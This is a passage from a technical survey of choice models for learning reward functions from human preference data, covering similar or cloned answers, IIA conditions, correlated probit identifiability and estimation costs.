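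### Repairing the example with nested logit

Xu and colleagues leave the repair to future work, but nested logit can correct their example of three answers. Put the two popular answers in one group and the third in another, and let λ be the dissimilarity parameter. The group of two has a value λ·ln 2 higher than either of its members alone, and people choose it with odds of 1.5 to 1. The inferred advantage of the popular kind is therefore

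ln 1.5 − λ·ln 2.

| λ | Inferred advantage of the popular kind |
|---|---|
| 1 (Boltzmann model) | −0.29 |
| 0.75 | −0.11 |
| 0.585 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 0 (limit) | 0.41 |

The ranking is right if λ is below 0.585 and wrong if it is above. With n similar answers and a share p of people who want that kind, the advantage of that kind is ln(p/(1 − p)) − λ·ln n. In the Oppenheimer experiment, with three similar answers and 70 percent support, any λ below 0.77 would have given the right ranking. A rough value of λ is therefore enough to recover the ranking, but the size of the gap depends heavily on λ. LESS would also correct the ranking if it gave the two popular answers a similarity above one third.

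As in the A, B, B' example, a single choice set is not enough to identify λ, but adding queries with one answer of each kind would show that λ is near zero here. The researcher would still have to know which answers belong together. In the Oppenheimer experiment, answers can be grouped by the model that wrote them, but most feedback datasets have no such convenient label.

### Duplicates spread across a dataset of pairs

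Having annotators compare two answers at a time prevents duplicates from splitting the vote within a query, but duplicates elsewhere in the dataset can still distort the rewards when annotators disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that the standard method of fitting a reward model ranks answers by their average win rate against all the answers in the dataset, provided that developers draw the pairs uniformly at random and the model can assign any reward to each answer.

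Maximum likelihood adjusts an answer's reward until the model predicts as many wins for that answer as people actually gave it. The predicted and observed average win rates therefore match, and a higher reward always means a higher predicted average. In practice, the fit also includes a small penalty γ on large rewards. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, give the exact relationship for each answer x:

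observed average win rate of x = predicted average win rate of x + γ·r(x).

Fitting one Boltzmann model to many people's comparisons averages their preferences, and the average depends on which answers are in the dataset. This would hardly matter if a single Boltzmann model described everyone, because the fit could then reproduce the result of every comparison. When people disagree, no set of rewards may be able to do that, so the fit can only approximate the results. Adding a near-duplicate of an answer, which Procaccia and colleagues call an approximate clone, gives extra weight to every comparison that involves the original.

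They illustrate this with three answers and three groups of annotators, who make up 40, 30 and 30 percent of the population. The first group ranks the answers a > b > c, the second c > a > b, and the third b > c > a. The table shows the average win rates before and after adding an exact clone of c. Each average counts an answer's comparison with itself as one half.

| Answer | Win rate against a | Against b | Against c | Average without the clone | Average with the clone |
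|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| b | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| c | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

Most people prefer b to c and c to a, so adding a clone of c helps b and hurts a. If γ is negligible, a Boltzmann fit puts a ahead of b by about 0.12 without the clone and b ahead of a by about 0.10 with it, even though nobody's preferences have changed. In a list, near-duplicates take votes from each other, but here the clone mainly changes the order of two other answers.

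### Weighting answers by how unusual they are

Procaccia and colleagues correct for near-duplicate answers by giving less weight to comparisons that involve answers that closely resemble many others. They represent each answer as a point in a space of features, such as a text embedding. An answer's weight is the fraction of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. A comparison's weight is the product of its two answers' weights.

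Suppose the space is a unit square with answers at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate of the third answer at (0.9, 1) reduces the third answer's weight to 0.025 and gives the new one 0.395. Their combined weight is 0.42, slightly more than the third answer's original 0.375, and the other two weights fall to 0.34 and 0.24. The weighted fit ranks answers by a weighted average win rate, so the third answer and its near-duplicate would together count about as much as the third answer did before.

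Procaccia and colleagues proved that this estimator is robust to approximate clones. For any set of answers and any tolerance, adding a new answer changes no reward by more than the tolerance if the new answer is close enough to an existing one. The proof assumes that nearby answers have similar rewards for every annotator and that the dataset has enough comparisons of every pair to determine the true win rates. The standard fit is not robust even to exact clones. Developers could handle exact clones by merging the clones' data, but that would not help with paraphrases.

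In a case study, GPT-4o-mini wrote short descriptions of Paris about food, art or romance. It also simulated three groups of annotators with the same pattern of disagreement as in the table above. A second dataset added descriptions about restaurants, which are near-duplicates of the ones about food. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons, and Procaccia and colleagues averaged the results over 20 training runs. Adding the restaurant descriptions changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art with the standard fit, but the average rewards stayed roughly the same with the weighted fit.

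The case study shows that the effect can occur with real text and a neural network, but Procaccia and colleagues chose the annotators' preferences to produce it. They say that the study does not show how common clones are in practice. They estimated each answer's weight by scattering 100,000 random points through the 1,500-dimensional embedding space and counting how many fell nearest to that answer. In so many dimensions, almost all random points are far from every answer, so the nearest answer may not be the one in the least crowded region. The researchers also tried limiting the space to points nearer to the observed answers, and romance again came first in both datasets.

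The method changes how much each comparison counts but not the model of how a person makes it. It still assumes that each annotator follows the Boltzmann model, and it fits a single reward function under that same model. LESS also gives less weight to crowded options, but within the choice probability, so the two approaches solve different problems. Weighting whole queries would not correct Xu and colleagues' example, because the shares within each query would still be 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Nested logit would not correct the example with the cloned answer c, because it gives the same probabilities as the Boltzmann model for a pair from different groups, and c and its clone split evenly under either model. A dataset of lists from a divided population could need both corrections.

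Stable rewards may still be inaccurate. Procaccia and colleagues also proved that when annotators disagree, no method can reliably recover their average reward from pairwise choices, even with unlimited data. For example, if people choose b over a two thirds of the time, everyone may value b more by ln 2, or half may slightly prefer a while the other half prefer b so strongly that they almost always choose it. In the second case, b's average advantage could be arbitrarily large.

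### Luce's IIA, Arrow's IIA and independence of clones

Xu and colleagues criticize RLHF for assuming IIA, while Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, criticize it for violating IIA. Both criticisms are right because they refer to different conditions. Xu and colleagues mean Luce's condition, whereas in voting theory IIA usually means a condition that the economist Kenneth Arrow imposed on rules for combining many people's preferences.

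| Condition | What it applies to | What it requires | Standard reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luce's IIA | A model of choice | The odds between two options do not depend on what else is available | Assumes it |
| Arrow's IIA | A rule for combining preferences | The group's order of two options depends only on how each person orders those two | Violates it |
| Independence of clones | A voting rule | Adding a clone does not change whether an unrelated candidate wins, or whether one of the clones does | Violates it |
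| Robustness to approximate clones | A method of learning rewards | Adding a near-duplicate barely changes any reward | Violates it |

In an example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, RLHF violates both voting conditions. Two people prefer red to green and green to blue, while three prefer blue to red and red to green. With only red and blue available, blue wins by three votes to two. When green is included, red wins 7 pairwise comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so red has the highest average win rate and RLHF gives it the highest reward. This violates Arrow's IIA because adding green changes the winner from blue to red, although nobody has changed their preference between the two.

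It also violates independence of clones, which Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987. He counted candidates as clones if no voter ranks any other candidate between them. Red and green are clones in this sense because nobody here ranks blue between them, yet everyone prefers red to green, so clones need not be near-duplicates. Procaccia and colleagues instead define clones by their closeness in feature space. They also require the whole reward function to stay stable, not just the winner.

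An and Du (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that a training objective can implement a voting rule even when its designers meant to stay neutral. The rule here is closest to the Borda count, which scores candidates by their pairwise wins. Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing it with a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution beats on average in head-to-head majority votes. In their example, the lottery always picks blue. Maximal lotteries are independent of clones and satisfy a probabilistic version of Arrow's IIA, and some existing training methods already approximate them. But the lotteries depend only on the sizes of majorities, so they do not provide a reward function that measures how much people want each answer.

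### Training on lists and ranked choices

Most recent work that trains on comparisons of more than two answers assumes Luce's IIA or drops it for reasons unrelated to similarity. Tang and Feng's first choice model is the Boltzmann model, which assumes IIA. When annotators name the best few answers in order, the model applies the same formula to the remaining answers after each pick. Earlier methods from 2019 and 2024 also retain IIA, using similar formulas as loss functions without describing them as choice models.

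Tang and Feng's second model, called Mallows-RMJ, does drop IIA. It assumes a central ranking of all the answers, and an answer's probability shrinks by a factor φ for every available answer that ranks above it:

P(i) = φ^d / (1 + φ + … + φ^(n−1)),

where d is the number of available answers ranked above i and n is the number available. If φ is 0.5 and A ranks just above B, people choose A over B with odds of 2 to 1. Adding an answer that ranks between them raises the odds to 4 to 1. An answer that ranks above or below both leaves the odds unchanged. The effect of a new answer therefore depends on its rank and not on its resemblance to A or B.

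Dropping IIA in this way does not solve Xu and colleagues' problem. With shares of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, Mallows-RMJ also fits best when the less popular kind ranks first. If annotators instead name their two favorite answers in order, the majority names both answers of the popular kind. In this example, the Boltzmann model, which assumes IIA, then correctly ranks the popular kind first, though the gap of ln 2 (about 0.69) is larger than the 0.41 from pairs. The Mallows-RMJ objective for two picks still ranks the less popular kind first, and would do so until two thirds of people wanted the popular kind.

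Tang and Feng's experiments could not have revealed this problem, because a single reward model scored every answer and there was no divided population whose votes near-duplicates could split. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The two list-based methods used five answers per prompt. The first two columns give win rates against GPT-4 Turbo's answers on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions. The last column gives win rates against an earlier GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems.

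| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% |
| Boltzmann model, best of five | 48.1% | 41.3% | 35.6% |
| Mallows-RMJ, best two of five | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |

On AlpacaEval 2, most of the list-based methods' advantage over DPO disappears after adjusting for length, which suggests that they gained there largely by producing longer answers. Mallows-RMJ also did well when Tang and Feng trained it on pairs alone, scoring 48.7 percent on AlpacaEval 2 before the adjustment and 36.5 percent on Arena-Hard. IIA places no restriction on a single pair, so dropping IIA cannot explain that gain. The correlated probit of Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, by contrast, drops IIA in a way that can account for similarity.

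## How much data it takes to learn which options are similar

How much data a model needs depends mainly on where the similarity information comes from. If a researcher supplies it, as a kernel for LESS, a tree for nested logit or a road map for path-size logit, the model has to estimate at most one or two extra parameters from the choices. A model that learns similarity from the choices themselves has to estimate a parameter for every pair of options, and ordinary pairwise comparisons cannot determine those parameters, however many people take part.

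### When the researcher supplies the similarity

LESS adds no parameters to estimate, path-size logit adds one weight, and nested logit with known groups can use a single dissimilarity parameter, λ.

Estimating λ takes a manageable amount of data. Suppose the researcher knows that B and B' are equally good and belong to the same group, but not how A compares with them. Separating λ from A's reward requires both choices between A and B and choices among all three. If the true λ is 0.5 and all the rewards are equal, about 1,700 choices of each kind give an estimate of λ with a standard error of 0.1, and about 170 of each give a standard error of 0.3. If every group shares the same λ, the number of choices needed does not grow with the number of options.

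### What pairwise comparisons leave open

The correlated probit is a natural model for learning similarity, because its covariance matrix Σ has an entry for every pair of options. But some changes to Σ and the vector of average rewards μ can never affect a choice. Adding the same amount, even a random one, to all of a person's rewards leaves the ranking of the options unchanged, as does multiplying all the rewards by a positive number. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues rule out such changes by requiring the average rewards to sum to zero, each row of Σ to sum to zero, and the n variances to sum to n.

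This normalization measures each option against the average of the whole set, which changes what a correlation means. Three options with independent noise of equal size now have pairwise correlations of −0.5. In the A, B, B' example, the correlation between B and B' falls from 0.8 to 0.36, and A's correlation with each of them becomes −0.82. The normalization preserves the ratios between the variances of the options' differences, and those ratios are what choices can reveal.

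With three options, the normalized model has four unknowns, two for the average rewards and two for the covariances, but pairwise comparisons provide only three probabilities. With n options, there are n − 2 more unknowns than pairs. For example, 100 options have 5,048 unknowns and 4,950 pairs.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that, for any three or more options and any μ and Σ, infinitely many other values give exactly the same pairwise probabilities. For example, when all options have the same average reward, the difference between any two is symmetric around zero, so each wins half the time whatever Σ is. In the A, B, B' example, pairwise data look the same whether B and B' are unrelated or practically identical.

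The ambiguity remains when rewards are unequal. Suppose people choose x over y 69 percent of the time, y over z 69 percent, and x over z 84 percent. These figures fit a model with independent noise of equal size if y's reward is midway between those of x and z. They also fit a model in which x and y are similar, so that the noise in their difference has a standard deviation of 1, compared with 1.25 for x and z and 1.5 for y and z. In that model, the reward gap between y and z is one and a half times the gap between x and y. Pairwise data therefore determine neither the similarities nor the relative sizes of the reward gaps. Choices among all three options would separate the two explanations, because people would pick x 63 percent of the time under the first and 59 percent under the second.

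### How choices among three options settle the question

A triangle shows why a third option helps. Let each corner be an option, and let the length of each side be the standard deviation of the difference in noise between the two options it connects. Similar options are then close together. If the three average rewards are equal, the probit formula for A's share becomes

P(A) = 1/2 − (angle at A) / 360°,

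and the same holds for B and B'. Suppose people pick A 43 percent of the time and each of the others 28.5 percent. The angles are about 26, 77 and 77 degrees, so the side between B and B' is 0.45 times as long as the side from A to either of them. These are the shares and proportions that a correlation of 0.8 produces.

When the rewards are unequal, the researcher also has to find the average differences between them. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues start with the pairwise probabilities, which give how many standard deviations each average difference lies from zero. With those fixed, the probability that one option beats both others rises steadily with the correlation between the two differences. Only one correlation therefore matches the data, and it gives the angle at that option's corner of the triangle. The angles determine the triangle's shape, and the average rewards follow.

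This argument needs more than a record of which option won. For three options, best-of-three data alone yield two independent shares, too few for four unknowns. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues combine them with pairwise comparisons of the same options, using the identity

P(i over j over k) = P(j over k) − P(j is the best of the three).

The combined data contain five independent numbers, as do full rankings of the three options.

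With more than three options, each group of three gives a triangle of known shape but unknown size. When two triangles share a side, that side has the same length in both, which puts them on the same scale. Repeating this across the triangles gives the distance between every pair of options, and those distances determine Σ.

### How the number of observations grows

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues give an algorithm that estimates every entry of μ and Σ to within ε, provided the researcher can choose which triples to ask about. The number of three-way rankings it needs grows as n²/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove a matching lower bound. Every pair of options must appear together in at least on the order of 1/ε² observations, because otherwise there are two different covariance matrices that no method can reliably tell apart. Each three-way observation covers only three pairs.

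With 100 options there are 4,950 pairs, so the researcher needs at least 1,650 different triples to cover them all. Suppose the researcher wants 95 percent confidence that every estimated covariance is within 0.0125 of its true value, on a scale where the average variance is 1. The lower bound then requires each pair to appear about 300 times, or roughly half a million observations in total. Doubling the number of options would quadruple that total. By comparison, a Boltzmann model of the same 100 options has only 99 unknown rewards.

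The algorithm's guarantee also contains the factor γ⁻²⁴, where γ is a lower limit on the probability of every possible ranking of any three options. Halving γ multiplies the sample size the guarantee requires by about 17 million. The guarantee is weakest for near-duplicates, the options that most need a similarity correction. They make γ small because a third option, A, seldom ranks between two options, B and B', whose noise is highly correlated. The ranking B over A over B' has a probability of 0.17 when the noise is independent, 0.07 when B and B' have a correlation of 0.8, and 0.016 when the correlation is 0.99.

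The factor is about 5 billion billion even in the best case, when all six rankings are equally likely. The lower bound has no such factor, so the true data requirement could be far smaller than the guarantee suggests. The theory reliably describes how the requirement grows with n and ε, but gives little information about how it depends on rare rankings.

For language models, the growth with n already makes the data requirement impractical. Each item is a prompt and an answer, so 1,000 prompts with four answers each make 4,000 items and about 8 million pairs. At 300 appearances per pair, the researcher would need 800 million observations. Most of these would mix answers to different prompts, which makes no sense because people choose among answers to the same prompt. If the choices are anonymous, the researcher can learn correlations only among answers to the same prompt. The researcher needs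 several choices from the same person to learn that people who like a blunt answer to one question also like blunt answers to others.

Describing answers by their features reduces how much there is to learn, as it did in Wise and Hausman's probit. If people differ in how much they care about each of 20 features, the covariance matrix of those 20 weights has 210 distinct entries, however many answers there are. But the researcher has to supply features that capture what people disagree about, which requires some of the outside knowledge that learning from choices was meant to replace.

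### Experiments with simulated and real preferences

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested how well learned correlations predict an individual's preferences. They drew six options for each person, gave the model that person's ranking of four, and had it predict which of the other two the person preferred. Unlike a Boltzmann model fitted to the whole population, a correlated model can use the ranking to make this prediction. They trained each model on 9,000 batches of 1,024 sampled observations. The table shows the median accuracy on simulated people.

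| Average rewards | Correlations | Boltzmann model | Probit from pairs | Probit from best-of-three data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Equal | Strong | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Equal | Random | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Unequal | None | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Unequal | Strong | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Unequal | Random | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

With equal average rewards, the probit trained on pairs did no better than guessing, as the theorem implies. With unequal rewards and strong correlations, it matched the probit trained on best-of-three data. In that case, pairwise probabilities contain partial information about similarity, and a model can predict well without finding the right Σ. With unequal rewards and no correlations, training on pairs produced covariance matrices with correlations that did not exist and lowered accuracy from 0.70 to 0.66.

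The results on real preferences were much closer together. The data came from ratings of jokes and films and from rankings of sushi.

| Data | Boltzmann model | Probit from pairs | Probit from best-of-three data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| MovieLens, films with at least 1,000 ratings | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Netflix, films with at least 150,000 ratings | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
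| Sushi, everyone ranked every item | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Sushi, larger menu with partial rankings | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

Across all 16 combinations of dataset and features, the best-of-three probit ranged from 0.01 below the Boltzmann model to 0.02 above it. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute the modest gain to strong average effects, meaning that some films and dishes are more popular than others, which the Boltzmann model already captures. The probit improved most where everyone had ranked the full menu.

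The similarity-aware model also needs enough data from each person. In a rerun with only three observations per person in training, its accuracy on the fully ranked sushi data fell to 0.62, below the Boltzmann model's 0.64, so estimating the correlations reduced accuracy overall. Matrix completion, a rival method that learns a separate profile for each user, fell much further, from 0.67 to 0.53.

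The learned correlations partly match common sense. In the Netflix data, the two volumes of *Kill Bill* had a correlation of 0.57 and the first two *Spider-Man* films 0.56. But *American Beauty* and *Being John Malkovich* had a correlation of 0.66, as high as the first two *Lord of the Rings* films. The same people tend to like both, although the films are not near-duplicates. In MovieLens, one of the strongest correlations was 0.61, between *Father of the Bride Part II* and *GoldenEye*. This is harder to explain by shared taste and may be an estimation error.

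Predicting the covariances from text embeddings of the films, instead of learning separate numbers for each film, left accuracy unchanged or lowered it by up to 0.04. This is a discouraging sign for language models, where most answers are new, so a model would have to rely on such features.

Correlations mattered more when Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used the models to design a sushi menu that would maximize the expected reward of each diner's favorite item on it. For a one-item menu, every model gave fatty tuna. For a two-item menu, the Boltzmann model gave fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, while the best-of-three probit gave sea urchin and tuna. Opinions about sea urchin varied widely, and people who disliked tuna tended to like sea urchin.

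Putting two dishes on a menu helps more when their rewards are less correlated. If both have the same average reward and a variance of 1, the expected reward of the better one exceeds that average by 0.18 when their correlation is 0.9, and by 0.64 when it is −0.3. Among the people held out for testing, more found their favorite sushi on the probit's menus of two and three items than on the Boltzmann model's. This measure counts favorites rather than total satisfaction, but it shows that models with similar accuracy on pairs can differ in how well they choose a set.

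These experiments measured how well the models predict preferences, not how accurately they recover one person's reward. The true rewards of the joke raters and sushi eaters are unknown. The researchers also constructed the three-way choices from ratings and rankings that people had given earlier. Nobody had to pick from a list containing two near-duplicates, so the data could show shared tastes but not whether people treat near-duplicates as a single option when they choose.

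### Differing tastes and the need for a third option

A parallel result covers mixed logit, where each person follows the Boltzmann model but people weigh the features of an answer differently. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) asked when a researcher can recover the distribution of these weights if each person in a large population answers one question.

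Pairwise comparisons are again insufficient. If half the people have weights β and the other half have −β, every pairwise comparison splits evenly, just as it would if nobody cared about any feature. Choices among three options can reveal the division. Suppose the options are an informal, a neutral and a formal answer, with formality scores of −1, 0 and 1. If everyone is indifferent, each answer receives a third of the picks. If half the people have a weight of 2 on formality and half have −2, the neutral answer receives only 12 percent and each of the others receives 44 percent.

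Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a theorem that Fox and colleagues proved in 2012. With at least three options, one pick per person is enough to determine the whole distribution of weights if extreme weights are sufficiently rare, the features of the options vary freely around zero, and the options people see are unrelated to their tastes. Rankings and additional pairs are unnecessary here because the researcher observes choices under many different combinations of features. Such variation can't help determine the covariances in the unrestricted probit, because its items have no features.

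Many pairwise comparisons from each person would also work. If the reward depends on d features, each person must answer at least d sufficiently different comparisons, and more in practice because answers are noisy. This is feasible for five features but not for the thousands of dimensions in a language model's representation of text.

To test the difference, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users, each with one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each user made one choice among phrases such as "act wild and crazy", and an algorithm sorted the users into types while training a language model for each type. For each type, the table shows how often the best-suited model ranked phrases as that type would.

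| Training data | First of the opposed types | Second of the opposed types | Third type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 0.515 | 0.550 | 0.651 |
| Choices among three | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.634 |
| Known types, with ample data | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.710 |

Choices among three options helped with the two opposed types, but much less than knowing the types would have. The comparison also slightly favors choices among three, because they provide more information than choices between two even when tastes do not differ, so not all of the improvement is evidence for the theorem.

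### Repeats, abstentions and response times

A researcher who has to use pairs can collect extra information with each one. An even split between two answers may mean that everyone is choosing inconsistently, that the population consists of two camps with firm opinions, or that people have no preference and answer only because the form requires it. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these cases.

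The distinction matters for similarity because people split evenly over near-duplicates as well as over answers that divide the population. Asking the same person again helps to tell the two cases apart. If the answers are near-duplicates, a person will switch about half the time, whereas people with firm preferences will repeat their first choice. Saravanan and colleagues measure persistent disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1 and show that it equals twice the difference between how often different people disagree and how often one person disagrees with their own earlier answer. If those rates are 50 and 20 percent, persistent disagreement is 0.6.

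Asking the same person about the same pair twice could therefore provide some of the information that a third option would. If momentary noise is the same size for every pair, the repeated answers show how widely people's lasting tastes differ over each pair, in units common to all pairs. Those spreads are the side lengths in the triangle. But the calculation assumes that a person's two answers are independent given their lasting taste. If people remember their first answer and repeat it for consistency, they will seem to have firm preferences between near-duplicates.

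Allowing people to answer "no preference" measures indifference more directly. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, ordinary comparisons alone identified the kind of disagreement hardly better than guessing. Repeated questions identified the camps and "no preference" answers identified the missing preferences, but reliably separating all three cases required both. The simulations used 512 ordinary labels per question and at most 64 of each special kind. Collecting that many for every pair in a large dataset would be expensive, so the researchers suggest collecting the special labels on a smaller calibration subset.

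A second answer from the same person is useful even if it concerns a different question. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows this for the average reward across different types of people, which cannot be learned from anonymous comparisons. In its example about summaries, one third of people strongly want a long one, one third strongly want a short one, and the rest slightly prefer a medium one. The long and short summaries have the highest average reward, but standard training favors the medium one. Linking each comparison to one other by the same person is enough to approximately correct this, without a full profile of that person.

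Response times provide information about preferences without requiring a second answer. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for one option or the other accumulates until it reaches a threshold. The larger the difference in reward, the faster the person tends to decide. If we ignore response times, the model gives the same choice probabilities as the Boltzmann model. With a threshold of 1, an indifferent person takes 1 unit of time on average, while someone with a reward difference of 3 takes about 0.33. When answers split evenly between two options, slow answers therefore suggest that people are indifferent, while fast ones suggest two groups with opposite preferences.

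Echenique and colleagues proved that choices and response times together determine the population's average preference, even if each anonymous person answers only once. They tested the method on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller payment today and $10 later. They compared the direction of the estimated preference with an average of separate estimates for each participant, where 1 is a perfect match. With 5,000 choices, adding response times raised the match only from about 0.994 to 0.998, because the choices alone already came close.

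The standard datasets for language models do not record response times, though recording them would take almost no extra effort. These times would be harder to interpret than those in the payment experiment. The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold, so a cautious person looks like an indifferent one. Reading two long answers also takes much longer than comparing two sums of money, and differences in reading speed could obscure the time spent deciding. Finally, the method recovers an average, but a model of similarity also needs the covariances.

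### What larger queries ask of human judges

Picking the best of three answers requires 50% more reading than picking the better of two. A pick among three equally likely options provides at most 1.58 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a pair, so the information per answer read is about the same. Ranking all three provides up to 2.58 bits for the same reading but requires a further decision. Larger queries therefore do not waste effort if the judge reads carefully. With long answers, people may skim the third or forget the first, which would add noise that this calculation ignores. Existing experiments by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues and by Chidambaram and colleagues cannot show how much, because Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used existing ratings and rankings, and Chidambaram and colleagues used simulated judges.

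Collecting choices from larger sets is worthwhile only if the researcher also replaces the Boltzmann model. Fitting a Boltzmann model to these choices can make the inferred reward worse, as in the Oppenheimer experiment. Pairwise comparisons avoid that error, but they don't reveal the correlations needed to correct it.

Developers who collected rankings may already have the data they need. Splitting rankings into separate pairs, as the InstructGPT team did, discards the information about which answers tend to be ranked high or low together, but the original rankings still contain it. A researcher collecting new data could use pairs for most of the dataset and add a smaller set of three-way rankings. If the groups of similar answers are already known, a few hundred three-way rankings would give a rough estimate of λ.

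## What the models cost to compute

To fit a choice model, an optimizer repeatedly adjusts the rewards and recalculates the likelihood, which is the probability the model gives to the observed choices. With 10,000 choices and 100 adjustments, this means calculating a million choice probabilities. Depending on the model, each probability can take a few exponentials or a calculation over every subset of the options.

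### Models with closed forms

For a choice among m options, the Boltzmann model requires computing m exponentials and one sum. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the log-likelihood is concave, so every local maximum is a global maximum.

Nested logit takes hardly more arithmetic than the Boltzmann model, with one exponential per option and one log-sum per group. It is harder to optimize because the rewards are divided by λ, which the researcher has to estimate at the same time. Suppose a person picks the better of two options in the same group, and their rewards differ by 1. The log-likelihood of that choice is −0.13 at λ = 0.5, −0.23 at λ = 0.75 and −0.31 at λ = 1. If the log-likelihood were concave in λ, its value at 0.75 would be at least −0.22, the average of the other two. Because it isn't concave, it can have several peaks, and an optimizer may stop at a low one. This may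 be why one of Aboutaleb and colleagues' hand-made groupings fit worse than the Boltzmann model, which it includes as a special case.

A researcher can avoid the problem by fitting the model in two steps. The first step estimates the rewards divided by λ from choices within groups, and the second estimates λ from choices between groups. Each step has a concave log-likelihood if the reward is a weighted sum of features, but the estimates are less precise than those from a joint fit.

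Mixed logit has no closed form. The usual method draws R random sets of weights and averages the Boltzmann probabilities, which takes R·m exponentials.

### The probit integral and the GHK simulator

In a probit model, an option is chosen if its reward exceeds the other m − 1 rewards, so its probability is an integral over m − 1 reward differences. The arcsine formula for the A, B, B' example works only because the three rewards are equal. Huch and Keane (2026) point out in *Amortized Inference for Correlated Discrete Choice Models via Equivariant Neural Networks* that in general there is no closed form for three or more options. Approximating the integral on a grid with 20 points per dimension takes 400 evaluations for three options and 512 billion for ten.

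Simulation avoids the grid. The simplest method draws the noise many times and counts how often each option has the highest reward plus noise. But this count changes in jumps as the rewards change, so an optimizer has no slope to follow. An option that never comes out highest also gets an estimated probability of zero, which has no finite logarithm.

The GHK simulator, named after Geweke, Hajivassiliou and Keane, solves both problems by handling one difference at a time. Take the A, B, B' example with equal rewards, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 between B and B'. A wins if B − A and B' − A are both negative. Two independent standard normal draws, z₁ and z₂, reproduce the variances and covariance of these differences:

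B − A = 1.41·z₁

B' − A = 1.27·z₁ + 0.62·z₂

The simulator then takes four steps:

1. Calculate the probability that A beats B. This happens when z₁ is negative, so the probability is 0.5.
2. Draw a value of z₁ from the negative half of the normal curve, where A does beat B.
3. Calculate the probability that A also beats B', given that value. This is Φ(−2.06·z₁).
4. Multiply the two probabilities, repeat with new draws, and average the products.

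| Draw of z₁ | A beats B | A also beats B' | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| −0.67 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| −1.64 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The products from these three draws average 0.42, and the exact probability is 0.43. Every product is positive and changes smoothly with the rewards and correlations. In this example, counting wins would take about 40 times as many draws to reach the same precision.

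Each additional option adds another conditional probability, whose cutoff depends on all the earlier draws. With ten options and 100 draws, computing one choice probability takes 900 evaluations of the normal curve, while the Boltzmann model needs ten exponentials. Halving the simulation error takes four times as many draws.

### The bias of simulated likelihood

The GHK simulator gives the right probability on average, but maximum likelihood uses the logarithm of that probability. Suppose two runs give 0.3 and 0.5 for a true probability of 0.4. Their average is correct, but the average of their logarithms is the logarithm of 0.387. Simulation noise therefore lowers the log-likelihood, most of all for parameter values where the simulator is noisiest, which pulls the estimates away from those values.

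Collecting more choices does not remove this bias, because each choice adds its own. *Computationally Efficient Estimation of Large Probit Models* (Ding, Imbens and colleagues, 2024) states in its survey of the field that simulated likelihood matches exact maximum likelihood in large samples if the number of draws grows with the square root of the number of choices. A dataset 100 times as large then needs ten times as many draws per choice, so the total work grows a thousandfold. The survey also describes alternatives with better theoretical properties, such as McFadden's method of simulated moments, which avoids the logarithm by comparing observed choices directly with the simulated probabilities.

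### Larger probit models

According to Ding and colleagues, researchers have mostly limited probit estimation to fewer than ten options. Their own method handles more than 100. It alternates between estimating the unobserved rewards behind each choice and updating the model to fit those estimates. The first step usually takes the most computation, because knowing which option was chosen cuts off part of the normal distribution and leaves one that is hard to work with. Ding and colleagues replace it with an ordinary normal distribution that has approximately the same mean and covariance, so they need no random draws. They also fix the model's scale so that updating the covariance only requires searching for a single number.

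On small problems, the method was about as accurate as simulated likelihood and considerably faster. On larger ones, it was faster and more accurate than two methods based on random sampling. However, the 2,000 simulated choices in these tests seemed too few for more than about 50 options, so larger problems still need more data despite the faster computation.

Ding and colleagues also fitted the model to 9,856 hotel searches on Expedia, each with 25 listed hotels. Different searches show different hotels, so they defined the covariances between positions in the list. The model can therefore learn how a customer's attention moves down the page, but not which hotels resemble each other.

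Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Variational Inference for Multinomial Probit Models under Large Choice Sets*, train a neural network to estimate the rewards behind each choice while fitting the probit model. With 20 options and one million simulated choices, this took about 28 minutes. An earlier method of the same general type took roughly 17 hours, about 36 times as long. Kim and colleagues did not run Markov chain Monte Carlo, the standard Bayesian sampling method, at this size because it required too much computation.

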